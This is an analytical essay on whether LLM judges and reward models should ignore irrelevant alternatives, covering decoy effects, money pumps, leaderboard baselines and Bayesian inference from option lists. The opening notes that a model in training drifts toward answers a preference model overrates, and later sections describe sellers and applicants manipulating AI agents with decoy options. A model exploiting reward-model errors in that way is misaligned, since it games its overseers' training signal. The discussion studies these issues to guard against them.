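General preference models may be easier to exploit than models that give each answer a single score. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, offer a heuristic argument for this. Suppose there are K answers and n labels for each pair. A general model that estimates every pair separately has only n labels for each estimate. A single-score model can combine all K − 1 comparisons that involve an answer, so its random errors tend to cancel. The guaranteed limit on the largest error is greater for the general model by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of K. With 16 answers, 50 labels per pair and 95%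 confidence, the formulas give limits of about 0.29 for the general model and 0.12 for the single-score model. The largest error matters because a language model in training will drift towards the answers that the preference model overrates most.

However, Formenti and colleagues assumed that one score per answer was correct, which favours the scoring model. If the true preferences form a cycle, the scoring model has errors that no number of labels can remove. They also compared upper limits, not measured errors, and a real general preference model is a neural network that can apply what it learns from one pair to similar ones. To find out which kind is easier to exploit in practice, someone would have to train both on the same labels, optimize a language model against each, and have people compare the results.

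## The case that a verdict should not depend on the other options

Several of the studies above call it a bias when an added option changes a model's choice. Doing so assumes the choice should have stayed the same. That assumption is easy to defend when the model is acting as a judge, because someone who asks which of two answers is better seems to be asking only about those two.

### The argument and its premises

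Spelled out for the vaccine answers, the argument has four premises:

1. A verdict on X and Y reports how well the two answer this request, compared with each other.
2. That comparison depends only on X, Y and the request.
3. Adding D changes none of them.
4. D tells the judge nothing new about any of them.

If all four are true, adding D shouldn't change the verdict. Anyone who defends a context effect has to deny at least one.

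The argument needs the premise that D is uninformative, which people often leave out. A verdict is the judge's estimate of how two options compare, and that estimate can improve even if the comparison itself stays the same. In an example from *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?*, a bet about the smallest prime factor of 1,019,489 looks poor until another bet on the list suggests what the factors are. Even in such a case, a judge that has already read every option learns nothing more from seeing D again.

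Other replies are possible even if D is uninformative. Amartya Sen argued that the meaning of choosing an option can depend on what the chooser turned down. If he is right, adding D can change X. The comparison may also depend on more than X, Y and the request, because the standard for a good answer may depend on which other answers were possible. Finally, a model can give a verdict without claiming that one option is better, as when the nurse prompt required it to hire exactly one of two tied candidates.

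Where the premises do hold, they support contraction consistency for a judge that always names one winner. If X is the best of three answers, it is also better than Y alone. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, note that such a chooser satisfies this condition exactly when a single ranking can explain all its choices. (They call the condition "independence of irrelevant alternatives", a third use of that name.)

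*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) cites Sen's proof that when a judge can declare ties, a single preference relation explains its choices only if they also satisfy an expansion condition. This condition requires that an option chosen from each of two sets also be chosen from the two sets combined. Suppose a judge calls every pair of answers a tie, but names only Y and D as joint winners when it sees X, Y and D together. Its choices satisfy contraction consistency but violate the expansion condition, because X ties with both Y and D in pairs, and those verdicts can't explain why it is excluded from the three-way result.

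When a judge's verdicts vary between runs, the argument supports regularity but not Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Adding a near-copy of X can halve X's share even if the judge's ranking of X and Y within each run stays the same. *Contraction Consistent Stochastic Choice Correspondence* (2009) gives a single condition on choice probabilities that covers both regularity and Sen's condition alpha.

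### Money pumps

A traditional argument for consistency is that someone with inconsistent preferences could be led to pay repeatedly for nothing. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells a 1955 story about a new professor with cyclic preferences. The professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full one. The dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the professor has paid $60 and is back to the original contract.

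Contraction consistency can fail without such a cycle, but a seller then has to change the list to exploit the chooser. Suppose a shopping agent picks phone plan Y over X, but picks X when a worse plan, D, is also on the list. The pump has two steps:

1. The agent has plan X. The seller offers to swap it for Y for $1. With only X and Y on the list, the agent prefers Y and pays.
2. The seller adds D and offers to swap Y for either X or D, again for $1. With all three on the list, the agent prefers X and pays.

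The agent has X again and has lost $2. The seller can now withdraw D and start over. This works only if the agent's preferences are strong enough that it will pay a small fee to act on them. Gustafsson assumes this is true of any strict preference if the fee is small enough.

The argument also assumes that X is the same thing on both lists. Gustafsson discusses John Broome's example of a traveller who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying home because it would be cowardly to stay home when the alternative is mountaineering. Staying home as a coward is a different outcome from simply staying home, so these preferences need not form a real cycle. It is hard to see how having D on the list could change a phone plan in a similar way.

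The usual objection is that an agent that expects both offers will refuse to trade. It can work out that it would swap back to X, so accepting the first offer means paying $2 for the plan it already has. Dougherty calls this the foresight response in *A Deluxe Money Pump* and answers it with a modified pump, as does Rabinowicz (2001) in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) offer another version in which the exploiter asks for money at the start.

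Their pump exploits cyclic preferences, but the same idea works against the shopping agent. This time the agent starts with plan Y, and the seller offers to go away for $1. If the agent declines, the seller will let it swap Y for X or D for free. The agent foresees that it would choose X from the three plans, so it is effectively choosing between Y minus $1 and X. Comparing only those two outcomes, it prefers Y and pays. Looking ahead led it to lose the dollar, when it could have kept Y for nothing by declining both offers.

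Paying seems reasonable for an agent that can predict its own later choice. Gustafsson accepts this about the version for cyclic preferences, but blames the preferences, which stop the agent from taking the free route. The agent could instead resolve to decline every offer and stick to that plan, but Gustafsson answers that an earlier resolution gives it no reason to turn down something it now prefers. If the agent escapes by changing its preferences, that only confirms that the old ones were at fault. A developer might not mind conceding this, since an instruction never to pay for something the user already has would save the dollar, whatever it implied about the agent's rationality.

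Philosophers and economists also disagree about whether a money pump is the right test. *On money pumps* (2001), by Cubitt and Sugden, shows that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency conditions and still be safe from money pumps. Rabinowicz, who designed several of the pumps, concludes in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006) that money-pump arguments don't establish that the conditions they are used to defend are inherently rational.

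Language models may also be harder to exploit with a money pump than in theory. The version with payment at the start assumes that the agent's preference depends on which plans it can still end up with, but a model may respond to every plan in its prompt. In the recruiter study, candidates who could not be hired still tended to shift the choice. The seller's opening offer already mentions D, and if that mention is enough to make the agent favour X, the agent will decline to pay, swap to X and lose nothing. The pump also requires D to reverse a clear preference, whereas the recruiter study mostly showed a decoy breaking a tie. An agent that barely prefers Y to X won't pay a noticeable fee to get Y.

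Gustafsson's argument concerns rationality rather than profit, so it doesn't depend on how often anyone meets a seller who could run the money pump. Developers do care about this risk, which is higher for a shopping agent than for a professor because online sellers control the list of options and can test many versions of it. The money pump therefore gives some support to contraction consistency for agents that trade. A judge that only reports verdicts can't lose money this way, but a seller could exploit software that acts on those verdicts automatically.

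### Steering the result by adding candidates

Manipulation is a problem even for a judge that never handles money. Valkanova and Yordanov warn that an AI recruiter prone to the attraction effect gives applicants a reason to submit a fake, inferior CV alongside their real one. If many applicants do this, the recruiter has more applications to assess, and their average quality is lower. Some applicants could also benefit by accident, because a database may hold an old CV that lists less experience and so acts as a decoy for the current one.

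Someone who controls the procedure can steer the result without adding options or using a procedure that looks unfair. Rubinstein and Salant point out that a chooser who violates contraction consistency can reach a different result by choosing in two steps instead of one. Suppose a judge picks X from X, Y and D, but picks Y from X and Y. Someone who wants X to win can show the judge all three answers at once. Someone who wants Y to win can hold a preliminary round, in which X beats D, and then have the judge compare X with Y.

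The same problem can arise when nobody is trying to cheat. A developer with 500 long answers may have to split them into batches and then compare the winners. Rubinstein and Salant call a chooser partition independent if every way of splitting a list leads to the same winner as the full list. This would be a useful test for an AI judge, because the developer could run it without knowing which answers act as decoys. A judge with one fixed ranking would pass, but so would a judge that always takes the first acceptable answer, so passing doesn't show that the judge chooses well.

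A rule open to this kind of steering can look sensible. In Rubinstein and Salant's example, a traveller first rules out any hotel that has fewer stars and a higher price than another, then applies a more complicated rule to the rest. Suppose the second rule ranks hotel C above A and A above B. With only A and C on the list, the traveller books C. If B is added, with more stars and a lower price than C, the traveller rules out C and books A, which ranks above B. The owner of A would benefit from having B listed, even though the traveller never books it.

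Regularity would prevent the trick with the inferior CV, because adding an option could never raise the original CV's chance of being chosen. Luce's IIA would also prevent it, but would allow a different trick. Suppose two applicants are tied and one of them submits a copy of her CV under another name. If the recruiter satisfies IIA, each of the three CVs gets a third of the choices, so her total chance rises from a half to two thirds. If her two CVs instead split her original share, her total chance stays at a half. The concern about manipulation therefore supports regularity but counts against IIA when applicants can submit copies.

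Regularity doesn't prevent every trick either. If the answer with the largest share wins, a supporter of Y can add a near-copy of X to split X's votes, which can make Y win without raising Y's share.

Manipulation matters for judges that report as well as agents that act, because people act on reports. But the risk of manipulation is a reason against depending on the other options only when someone with a stake in the result controls the list. Even a judge that gets useful information from the other options can be manipulated, since a supplier could add misleading ones. The risk is much lower when a developer writes all the options and has no favourite.

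### Rankings that depend on the baseline

Readers of a leaderboard assume that the order of two models reflects how those two compare. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, has an LLM judge compare each model's answers with those of one fixed baseline model, then ranks the models by how often they win. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of baseline matters by using each of 20 models in turn as the baseline, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Only 4 of the 20 models held the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings agreed on 61% of positions.

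These figures don't show how large the disagreements were. Two models with nearly equal win rates can swap places after a tiny change, and each swap changes both models' ranks.

Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to intransitive verdicts. They compared sets of three models on individual instructions. GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity on about 4% of instructions when the models differed clearly in strength and on 8% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23%, whatever the models' strength. Position bias explains part of this, but GPT-4-Turbo produced some intransitive verdicts even when swapping the order of the answers didn't change its preference. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but made intransitive verdicts more common, and so did allowing ties. Both judges date from 2023, so newer ones may do better.

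When the researchers averaged the verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycles among the models, and the remaining irregularities were small. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. This violates the strong assumption that one score per model can predict every win rate, but not ordinary transitivity, because the order of the models is still consistent.

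A ranking of models can depend on the baseline they are compared against, even when the judge is consistent. Suppose the judge scores answers to ten instructions and always prefers the higher score. Model P scores 5 on all ten. Model Q scores 9 on four and 3 on six. Against a baseline that always scores 4, P wins all ten comparisons and Q wins four, so P ranks higher. Against a baseline that always scores 7, P wins none and Q still wins four, so Q ranks higher. Some of the disagreement among the 20 rankings may have arisen this way, and a more transitive judge wouldn't remove that part.

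The ranking of P and Q depends on a third model because the benchmark never compares P and Q directly. This is not a context effect in the strict sense, because the judge sees only two answers at a time.

Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the results. With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 then takes 19 sets of comparisons instead of one, so they also propose a method that picks opponents of similar strength and needs about five.

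Comparing every pair makes the ranking depend on the whole field instead of one baseline. P beats Q on six of the ten instructions. In a field of P, Q and the weak baseline, P wins 80% of its comparisons and Q wins 40%. If the strong baseline replaces the weak one, P's win rate falls to 30% and Q's stays at 40%, so Q ranks above P.

The concern about comparability therefore supports requiring that the order of two models in a ranking depend only on how those two compare. This matters most for judges that only report, since the ranking is all they produce. Scoring each answer separately would keep scores comparable across different sets of answers, but it can reduce accuracy, as it did when Jev classified messages without seeing the full list of labels.

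### Adding green to red and blue

A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons can depend on the other options in the same way, and a chatbot trained with it then picks up that dependence. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, show this with five imaginary voters and three colours. Two voters rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two. But when every pair is equally common, the standard method follows the Borda count, which here ranks the colours by their total pairwise wins. Red comes first with 7 wins, 5 of them against green, while blue has 6 and green has 2.

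The researchers generated 2,048 comparisons from these rankings and used them to train Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name its favourite colour. When the only options were red and blue, the model trained with RLHF almost always answered blue. When green was added, it almost always answered red, even though no voter's preference between red and blue had changed.

Green resembles an attraction decoy, because all five voters prefer red to green but only three prefer blue to green. Yet no voter shows an attraction effect, since each has a fixed ranking. The reversal comes from how the training method combines their comparisons, as it did when a second description of food changed which description of Paris scored highest.

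The size of the effect depends on how often green appears in the data. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, blue would keep the highest score if red and blue were compared more than twice as often as green was compared with each of the other colours. The experiment also removed the usual penalty for moving far from the original model, which let a small difference in reward turn into near-certainty about one colour. A similar reversal in ordinary training would probably be less extreme.

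The experiment changes the set of options and keeps the voters' rankings fixed, so it tests contraction consistency. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe the result as a failure of IIA, whereas *RLHF and IIA* says that standard reward models satisfy IIA. They explain that the two papers use different definitions. The standard method satisfies Luce's condition but violates Arrow's.

As an alternative, Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose the maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for the possible answers chosen so that no other set would beat it in an expected majority vote. If one answer beats every other by a majority, it gets a probability of 1. The researchers prove that the target of Nash learning from human feedback is a maximal lottery. A model they trained with a related method answered blue almost every time, whether or not green was an option.

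The maximal lottery also satisfies a probabilistic version of Arrow's condition, but it can still violate regularity, as Nash learning did when a third answer, Z, completed a cycle. Adding green did not change the method's answer because blue still beat every other colour, but adding Z did because a majority preferred Z to the previous winner.

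## When the list of options is evidence

The argument that a verdict on X and Y should ignore D depends on the judge learning nothing new from D about X, Y or the request. That can be false when the judge is unsure about something. Someone wrote, stocked or submitted the options, and a judge who knows a little about how that happened can learn from which ones are on the list.

### The diner and the invitation

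The standard example comes from a 1957 book by Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, and Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) retell it in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*. A waiter offers a customer steak or fish, and the customer orders fish. The waiter then returns and says the kitchen also has frogs' legs and fried snails, and the customer switches to steak. The customer wants neither of the new dishes, but in this customer's experience only good restaurants serve them, and only a good restaurant can cook a steak properly.

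The switch violates contraction consistency because the customer picks steak from four dishes but fish from two. Still, it doesn't seem irrational.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, added a similar story. A guest would rather accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea than stay at home, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest learns something about the acquaintance from the second offer, which Sen calls the epistemic value of a menu.

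*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) explains the guest's behaviour by separating menu items from their consequences. "Tea" might mean tea in a home where people use cocaine or tea in a home where they don't. Suppose the guest values the first at 0, the second at 10, and an evening at home at 5. If the guest sees a 10% chance of cocaine, the invitation is worth 9, and the guest accepts. The offer of cocaine removes the doubt, and the value of tea drops to 0, below that of an evening at home. The guest ranks the outcomes the same way throughout.

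Sen concluded from such cases that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish cases where the menu changes the chooser's information from cases where it changes the criteria, as it does for a polite guest who won't take the last apple. The diner's criterion, a well-cooked steak, stays the same whatever else is on the menu. So even someone who insists that a judge apply one fixed standard can accept the diner's reasoning.

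In both stories, the added option shares a source with the option whose value changes. Hudík gives a medical version in *When x Becomes xү*, in which a patient prefers Physician 1 to Physician 2 but may switch after learning that Physician 1 also offers homeopathy. This lowers the patient's estimate of Physician 1's other treatments but not of Physician 2's. An LLM judge can be in the same position when two answers, X and D, come from the same chatbot. If D cites a study that doesn't exist, the judge has a reason to distrust X's citations too. A bad answer that resembles X can then legitimately count against X, whereas under the attraction effect it would make the judge more likely to choose X.

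### How strong the evidence has to be

The diner's reasoning works only for certain values and probabilities. Suppose steak is worth 10 in a good kitchen and 2 in a bad one, while salmon is worth 6 in either. The diner thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the kitchen is good. Steak is then worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 on average, so the diner orders salmon.

Now suppose good kitchens offer frogs' legs with probability 0.6 and bad ones with probability 0.05. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a kitchen offering frogs' legs is good is

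(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.84.

At that level of confidence steak is worth 8.7, well above the salmon.

| What the customer knows | Chance of a good kitchen | Value of steak | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the rest of the menu | 0.30 | 4.4 | salmon |
| The kitchen offers frogs' legs | 0.84 | 8.7 | steak |
| The kitchen does not offer frogs' legs | 0.15 | 3.2 | salmon |
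| The kitchen offers frogs' legs, but half of bad kitchens do too | 0.34 | 4.7 | salmon |

If seeing frogs' legs on the menu raises the customer's confidence in the steak, not seeing them has to lower it slightly. The average of the two confidence levels, weighted by how likely each case is, equals the original 0.3. Likewise, a judge that treats D's presence as evidence for X should think slightly less of X when D could have been on the list but isn't.

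The customer should choose steak over salmon if the chance that the kitchen is good is above one half. The customer starts with odds of 3 to 7 that it is good, so the evidence for steak must be at least 2.3 times as likely to come from a good kitchen as from a bad one. Frogs' legs are 12 times as likely to be on a good kitchen's menu, well above that threshold. But a bad restaurant that understands this reasoning has an incentive to offer them too. If more than about 26% of bad kitchens do, the customer should stick to salmon even when frogs' legs are on the menu.

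A chooser who learns from the list is also harder to exploit with a money pump. In the phone-plan version, the seller withdrew plan D after the second trade and started again. An agent that had taken D as evidence for plan X would still have that evidence after D was gone, so it would keep X and refuse the next swap, limiting any loss to $2.

Withdrawing D in the same conversation is a simple way to check this. A judge that learned something from D should still prefer X, just as the customer should still order steak if the waiter comes back a third time to say that the frogs' legs have sold out. If the preference disappears, the judge was not using D as evidence. A preference that persists is harder to interpret, because the judge may just be repeating itself, as Huber and colleagues suspected of their students.

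### Finding a place in the range

Diners and guests use a list to learn about the quality of their options, but shoppers may also use one to work out what they want. Wernerfelt (1995), in *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect*, proposed that shoppers often know how their tastes compare with other people's but not which product suits those tastes. They can rationally use the range of products on sale as a guide, and this can produce the compromise effect.

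Cunningham (2011), in *Comparisons and Choice*, illustrates the idea with hats. Someone may sensibly buy the large hat in a shop that stocks medium and large, but the medium in a shop that also stocks small. Suppose the customer doesn't know what this brand means by "medium", but knows that about 60% of people have smaller heads. If the two sizes are each meant for half the population, the customer is in the upper half and should take the large. If three sizes are each meant for a third, the customer is in the middle third and should take the medium.

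Whether this produces a compromise effect in a group depends on who is in the group. If the customers were spread evenly over the population, medium and large would sell equally well before and after the shop added small. But suppose 60% of customers place themselves in the middle third, split evenly on either side of the midpoint, and 20% place themselves in each outer third. Medium and large each sell to half the customers when they are the only sizes, but medium sells to 60% once the shop adds small. Adding an option has raised medium's share, which violates regularity, even though every customer has reasoned sensibly.

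Only a third of a population can be in its middle third. But people who don't know their own tastes may reasonably guess that they are about average, and the manufacturer may be serving a wider range of people than those in the shop.

*Contextual Inference in Markets* (Kamenica, 2008) models a market in which customers draw inferences from the options on offer and the firm knows what they will infer. The compromise effect appears in equilibrium, and so does choice overload, the tendency to buy less when there is more to choose from. In passages quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, Kamenica explains that overload occurs because firms introduce the most popular varieties first, so the average item on a longer list is less popular. If 50% of people like one flavour, 30% another and 20% a third, a customer with no idea which they like has a 50% chance of being satisfied in a shop that sells only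 the most popular flavour, but a 33% chance when picking at random from all three.

The firm in this model can profit from its customers' inferences. It may add what Kamenica calls a premium loss leader, an expensive product of needlessly high quality that loses money but makes customers more willing to buy the one below it. Manipulation is therefore a concern even when customers are rational, though they will give less weight to a list once they know who drew it up and why.

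An LLM judge that doesn't know how much detail a user wants could use a list in Wernerfelt's way. Suppose several chatbots that are good at interpreting requests have answered the same one. The judge can infer something about how long the answer should be from the range of lengths, and a middling length is a reasonable guess. But if an experimenter wrote the extremely long answer Z to test for a compromise effect, the judge can't learn anything about the user from its length.

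The compromise effect that GPT-4 showed as a recruiter is hard to explain this way. The prompt made the two qualifications equally important, so GPT-4 did not need to infer the employer's tastes from who had applied.

### Measuring the share due to inference

People could be reasoning from the list of options, but that doesn't show that they are. In *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt (1997) tried to measure how much of the effect such reasoning explains. Alongside an ordinary context-effect experiment, they asked people to place each available product on a scale from low price and quality to high price and quality. They then calculated how large the context effect would be if people chose based only on those positions.

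Suppose a shopper's ideal point is halfway along the line, at 0.5. The shopper sees two cameras and guesses that the cheaper one lies at 0.3 and the other at 0.8, so the cheaper one is closer to the ideal. A third, much more expensive camera then makes the second one look less extreme, and the shopper revises its position to 0.6, which makes it the closer of the two. If the shopper reports these positions, the method can predict the switch from them alone.

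For the products studied, inference accounted for two thirds of the average context effect and about half of the variation between product categories. If an added product moved choices by 12 percentage points, about 8 of them would come from inference. That is a substantial share, but the estimate applies to one set of products, and the researchers measured beliefs instead of changing them. A shopper who already liked the second camera for another reason might have placed it closer to their own ideal point, and the method would count that as inference.

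Choice data alone can't show how much of a context effect comes from inference. *Extending Compromise Effect Models* presents formulas that predict the compromise effect well, and describes them as "as-if" models that could fit the choices whatever the underlying process was. An AI judge's choices may likewise match Wernerfelt's predictions but come from a process other than inference.

### Why attraction fits less well

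An extreme option helps a shopper by showing how far the range extends. An attraction decoy is much less informative, because D differs only slightly from X and so barely changes the range. D is also worse than X in every respect, so a shop has little reason to stock it. Seeing it on a shelf might make a shopper question the shop's choices, but it would tell them little about which product suits them.

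A shopper could still infer that products like X are popular, as Huber and colleagues noted. In three controlled experiments and one natural one, Bertini and Wathieu found that people were willing to pay more for high-quality products and less for low-quality ones when there were many closely spaced alternatives. The researchers think that people who are unsure how much quality matters take a crowded market as a sign that other buyers care about small differences.

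This reasoning can favour either option when applied to decoys. Take a decoy with scores of (8, 3), as accurate as X at (8, 4) but slightly longer. If small differences in brevity suggest that people care about brevity, the decoy is evidence for Y, the short answer. But a shopper who sees a product sell despite a poor score on some attribute could infer that buyers don't care much about that attribute. By the same reasoning, the decoy suggests that people don't care much about brevity, which favours X.

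The original experiment's results don't fully match either reading. Decoys like (8, 3) gave the target, X, its largest boost, which fits the idea that buyers don't mind the weakness. By the same reasoning, a decoy of (7, 4), which falls short only on accuracy, should suggest that buyers don't mind inaccuracy, and so should hurt X. Such decoys also helped X in the experiment, though less. If an explanation allows opposite inferences from the same list, it needs separate evidence of what people inferred, which Zettelmeyer and colleagues set out to collect.

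### Learning what an attribute is worth

In Cunningham's model, the uncertainty is instead about how much each attribute matters. Its main assumption is that seeing larger values of an attribute makes people care less about a given difference in it. For example, a $100 saving seems larger among phones that cost $200 than among phones that cost $2,000.

Cunningham shows that for this inference to be sound, the chooser must be unsure how much a unit of the attribute is worth and must believe that attributes with larger typical values tend to be worth less per unit. Someone who has never heard of "nits", the unit of screen brightness, can't tell whether a difference of 100 nits matters. It probably does if the phones on the list range from 500 to 600 nits, but probably doesn't if they range from 500 to 2,000.

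In the simplest version of the model, multiplying one of the listed values by k multiplies the weight on that attribute by k to the power −γ, where

γ = (1/σ²) / (1/s² + n/σ²).

Here n is the number of options, σ measures how widely the values on a list vary, and s measures how unsure the chooser was beforehand about the attribute's worth. With three options and σ equal to s, γ is 1/4. If the price of a phone that nobody wants doubles, the weight on a dollar falls to 2^(−1/4), or 84%, of what it was. Suppose a shopper had valued an extra 10 points of quality at $90 and so turned down a phone that offered them for $100. The shopper now values them at $107 and buys that phone.

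The model gives a principled reason why changing a third option can alter a choice between the other two. But Cunningham notes that it makes no clear prediction about adding an option, which is what experiments on attraction and compromise usually do. Adding a $500 phone could raise or lower the typical price, depending on the prices the shopper had seen or remembered.

The predictions also depend on how the prompt describes the attributes. If D grows from 500 words to 900, the length values go up, so the judge should care less about length, which favours the longer answer, X. If the prompt gives brevity scores instead, the same change lowers D's score, so the judge should care more about brevity, which favours Y. Cunningham acknowledges a similar problem with describing a purchase by its price or by the money left over. A judge that was learning from D would reach the same conclusion from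 either description, provided the two contained the same information.

Cunningham also doubts that inference is the whole explanation in people, because similar effects appear when they know the list is random. In an experiment by Jahedi, people could buy one Starbucks voucher, two vouchers or none. The price of one option was openly drawn at random, so it had no bearing on what a voucher was worth. Two vouchers cost $4.20. Raising the price of a single voucher from $4.00 to $4.40 made it a textbook decoy, since it then cost more than two. This raised the share of people buying two from 39% to 47%, although fewer than 0.5% bought the single one at either price.

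Cunningham compares this to an optical illusion. A grey patch looks lighter against a dark background because comparing a surface with its surroundings is usually a good way to judge its shade. The patch still looks lighter to someone who knows the comparison is misleading. Similarly, people may have a habit of judging options against each other, which works well in shops but misleads them in experiments. If language models learned this habit from human writing, they may have done so without the conditions that make it useful.

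### When a third answer agrees with the first

The frying pans and CVs in the earlier studies came with their attributes stated, so a third option added little information about the other two. But when the options are answers to a question, another answer can help a judge decide whether the claims in the others are true.

Suppose X and Y mostly agree on how a vaccine works but give different figures for how long its mRNA stays in the body. The judge considers the two figures equally likely to be right. D is wordier than X and explains things less well, but it gives the same figure as X. All three are independent samples from a chatbot that gives the right figure with probability 0.6 and any particular wrong figure with probability 0.1.

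D had a 0.6 chance of matching X's figure if X is right, but only a 0.1 chance if Y is right, since D would then have had to make the same mistake as X. The odds that X is right instead of Y therefore go from even to 6 to 1.

X and Y could both be wrong, but this doesn't affect those odds. If there are five possible figures, all equally plausible before the judge reads any answers, X has a 40% chance of being right before D arrives and an 80% chance if D agrees with it. If D gives a figure that matches neither, X and Y each drop to 30%.

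A judge that reasons this way will show an attraction effect. D is worse than X and the judge never picks it, yet adding D raises X's share and lowers Y's. This violates regularity, but it is the right response. Developers rely on the same reasoning when they ask a model the same question many times and keep the most common answer, a method called self-consistency.

If D is as well written as X, the change in X's own share can be misleading. Suppose the judge considers only X's figure and Y's, and picks each in proportion to its chance of being right. With D on the list, it gives 86% of its picks to the two answers with X's figure, or 43% each. X's share has fallen from 50% to 43%, although the judge's confidence that X is right has risen from 50% to 86%. An experimenter has to add up the shares of answers that make the same claim to see this.

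A pointwise judge can't use agreement among answers, but a developer can group answers that make the same claim and count them outside the judge. This keeps scores comparable between lists and lets people inspect how agreement is used.

### Copies, shared mistakes and selection

The 6-to-1 odds depend entirely on D being an independent sample. If D is a rewording of X, it will give X's figure whether that figure is right or wrong, and the odds stay even. Intermediate cases are more common. Suppose D copies X's figure with probability c and is otherwise independent. The odds are then

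(c + 0.6(1 − c)) / (c + 0.1(1 − c)).

Even a little copying makes a large difference. The table starts from even odds each time.

| How D came to agree with X | Chance of this if X is right | Chance of this if Y is right | Odds that X is right instead of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sample | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6.0 |
| 10% chance of copying | 0.64 | 0.19 | 3.4 |
| 50% chance of copying | 0.80 | 0.55 | 1.5 |
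| Certain copy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Someone searched 20 samples for one that agrees | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.1 |
| Independent sample, but X's figure would be a common mistake | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.0 |

Searching through 20 samples for a matching answer is like an applicant or supplier controlling the list. Anyone who looks hard enough can find an answer that agrees with theirs, so finding one is almost no evidence. Planted answers would have little effect on a judge that accounts for this, but a judge that treats every answer as an independent sample would give them the full 6 to 1.

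Shared mistakes are harder to deal with, because they can occur without anyone cheating. If the chatbot makes one particular mistake 30% of the time, agreement on that figure favors it by only 2 to 1. On a trick question, the chatbot might give a popular misconception 50% of the time and the right figure 20% of the time. A judge that knew it was facing such a question should treat agreement on the popular figure as evidence against it, at odds of 2 to 5. Taking more samples doesn't help, because even a hundred would only show more clearly that the chatbot tends to give the misconception.

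Using a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. The study by Bakshi and colleagues suggested that related models tend to do well and badly on the same prompts, so a judge that counted two versions of Mistral Small as independent sources would probably be overconfident.

Most LLM judges see only the texts, with no record of where they came from, but they can still make an informed guess about whether two texts are independent. If X and D give the same figure but differ in structure, examples and wording, they are more likely to be independent than if they share an odd turn of phrase. A judge that uses agreement as evidence should therefore give it more weight when the texts are otherwise different. Explanations based on ease of comparison instead predict that D helps X most when the two are nearly alike. An experimenter could test these predictions by varying D's wording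 while keeping its claims and quality the same.

### The condition and a test

All these cases follow one rule:

odds after seeing the list = odds before × P(list if X is better) / P(list if Y is better).

The list is evidence about X and Y only if the two probabilities differ. Several of the shifts in AI models probably fail this condition. A decoy is no more likely to have a particular pronoun if the target is the better nurse. An unrelated news topic on Jev's list of labels has no obvious bearing on which of two banking labels fits a message.

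In other cases it is hard to tell from the texts alone whether a judge is learning from the list. The two probabilities depend on how the list came about, so a natural test is to keep the texts fixed and change only what the judge is told about their origin. In one version, the judge is told that all three answers are independent samples from the same chatbot. In another, the judge is told that someone made D by rewording X without changing its claims. In a third, the judge could be told that a person who wanted X to win had searched for D.

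If the judge is using D as evidence, adding D should raise X's share in the version with independent samples and have little or no effect in the other two. If X gains just as much when the judge believes D is a rewording, something else is causing the gain.

The statement about origins might change the verdict by itself, for example by making the judge suspicious of all the answers. Each version therefore needs a matching prompt with only X and Y, worded as closely as possible. Suppose adding D raises X's share from 50% to 70% when the prompt describes D as independent, and from 50% to 58% when it describes D as a rewording. Then 12 of the 20 points depend on the judge's beliefs about where D came from, and the other 8 do not. With 900 verdicts in each of the four conditions, spread over many questions, the standard error of the 12-point difference would be about 3 points, or somewhat more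 if verdicts on the same question are correlated.

A judge might also fail the test because it ignored or disbelieved the statement. To rule this out, the experimenter can ask the judge afterwards which answers were independent, or ask in a separate run how much D's agreement should count. A judge that correctly explains why a rewording adds no evidence, but still moves 20 points towards X, is like Jahedi's customers, who knew that the price was random.

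Research on wording offers a precedent. People tend to rate beef more highly when the label says "75% lean" than when it says "25% fat". Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, note that a speaker's choice of description depends on what the speaker is comparing the beef with, and that listeners draw inferences from that choice. Their two experiments suggest that these inferences are enough to produce the effect and that blocking them may remove it. If so, part of what looks like a bias caused by wording is a reasonable response to the information the wording conveys. The experiments didn't add or remove options, so they support the method more than any conclusion about decoys.

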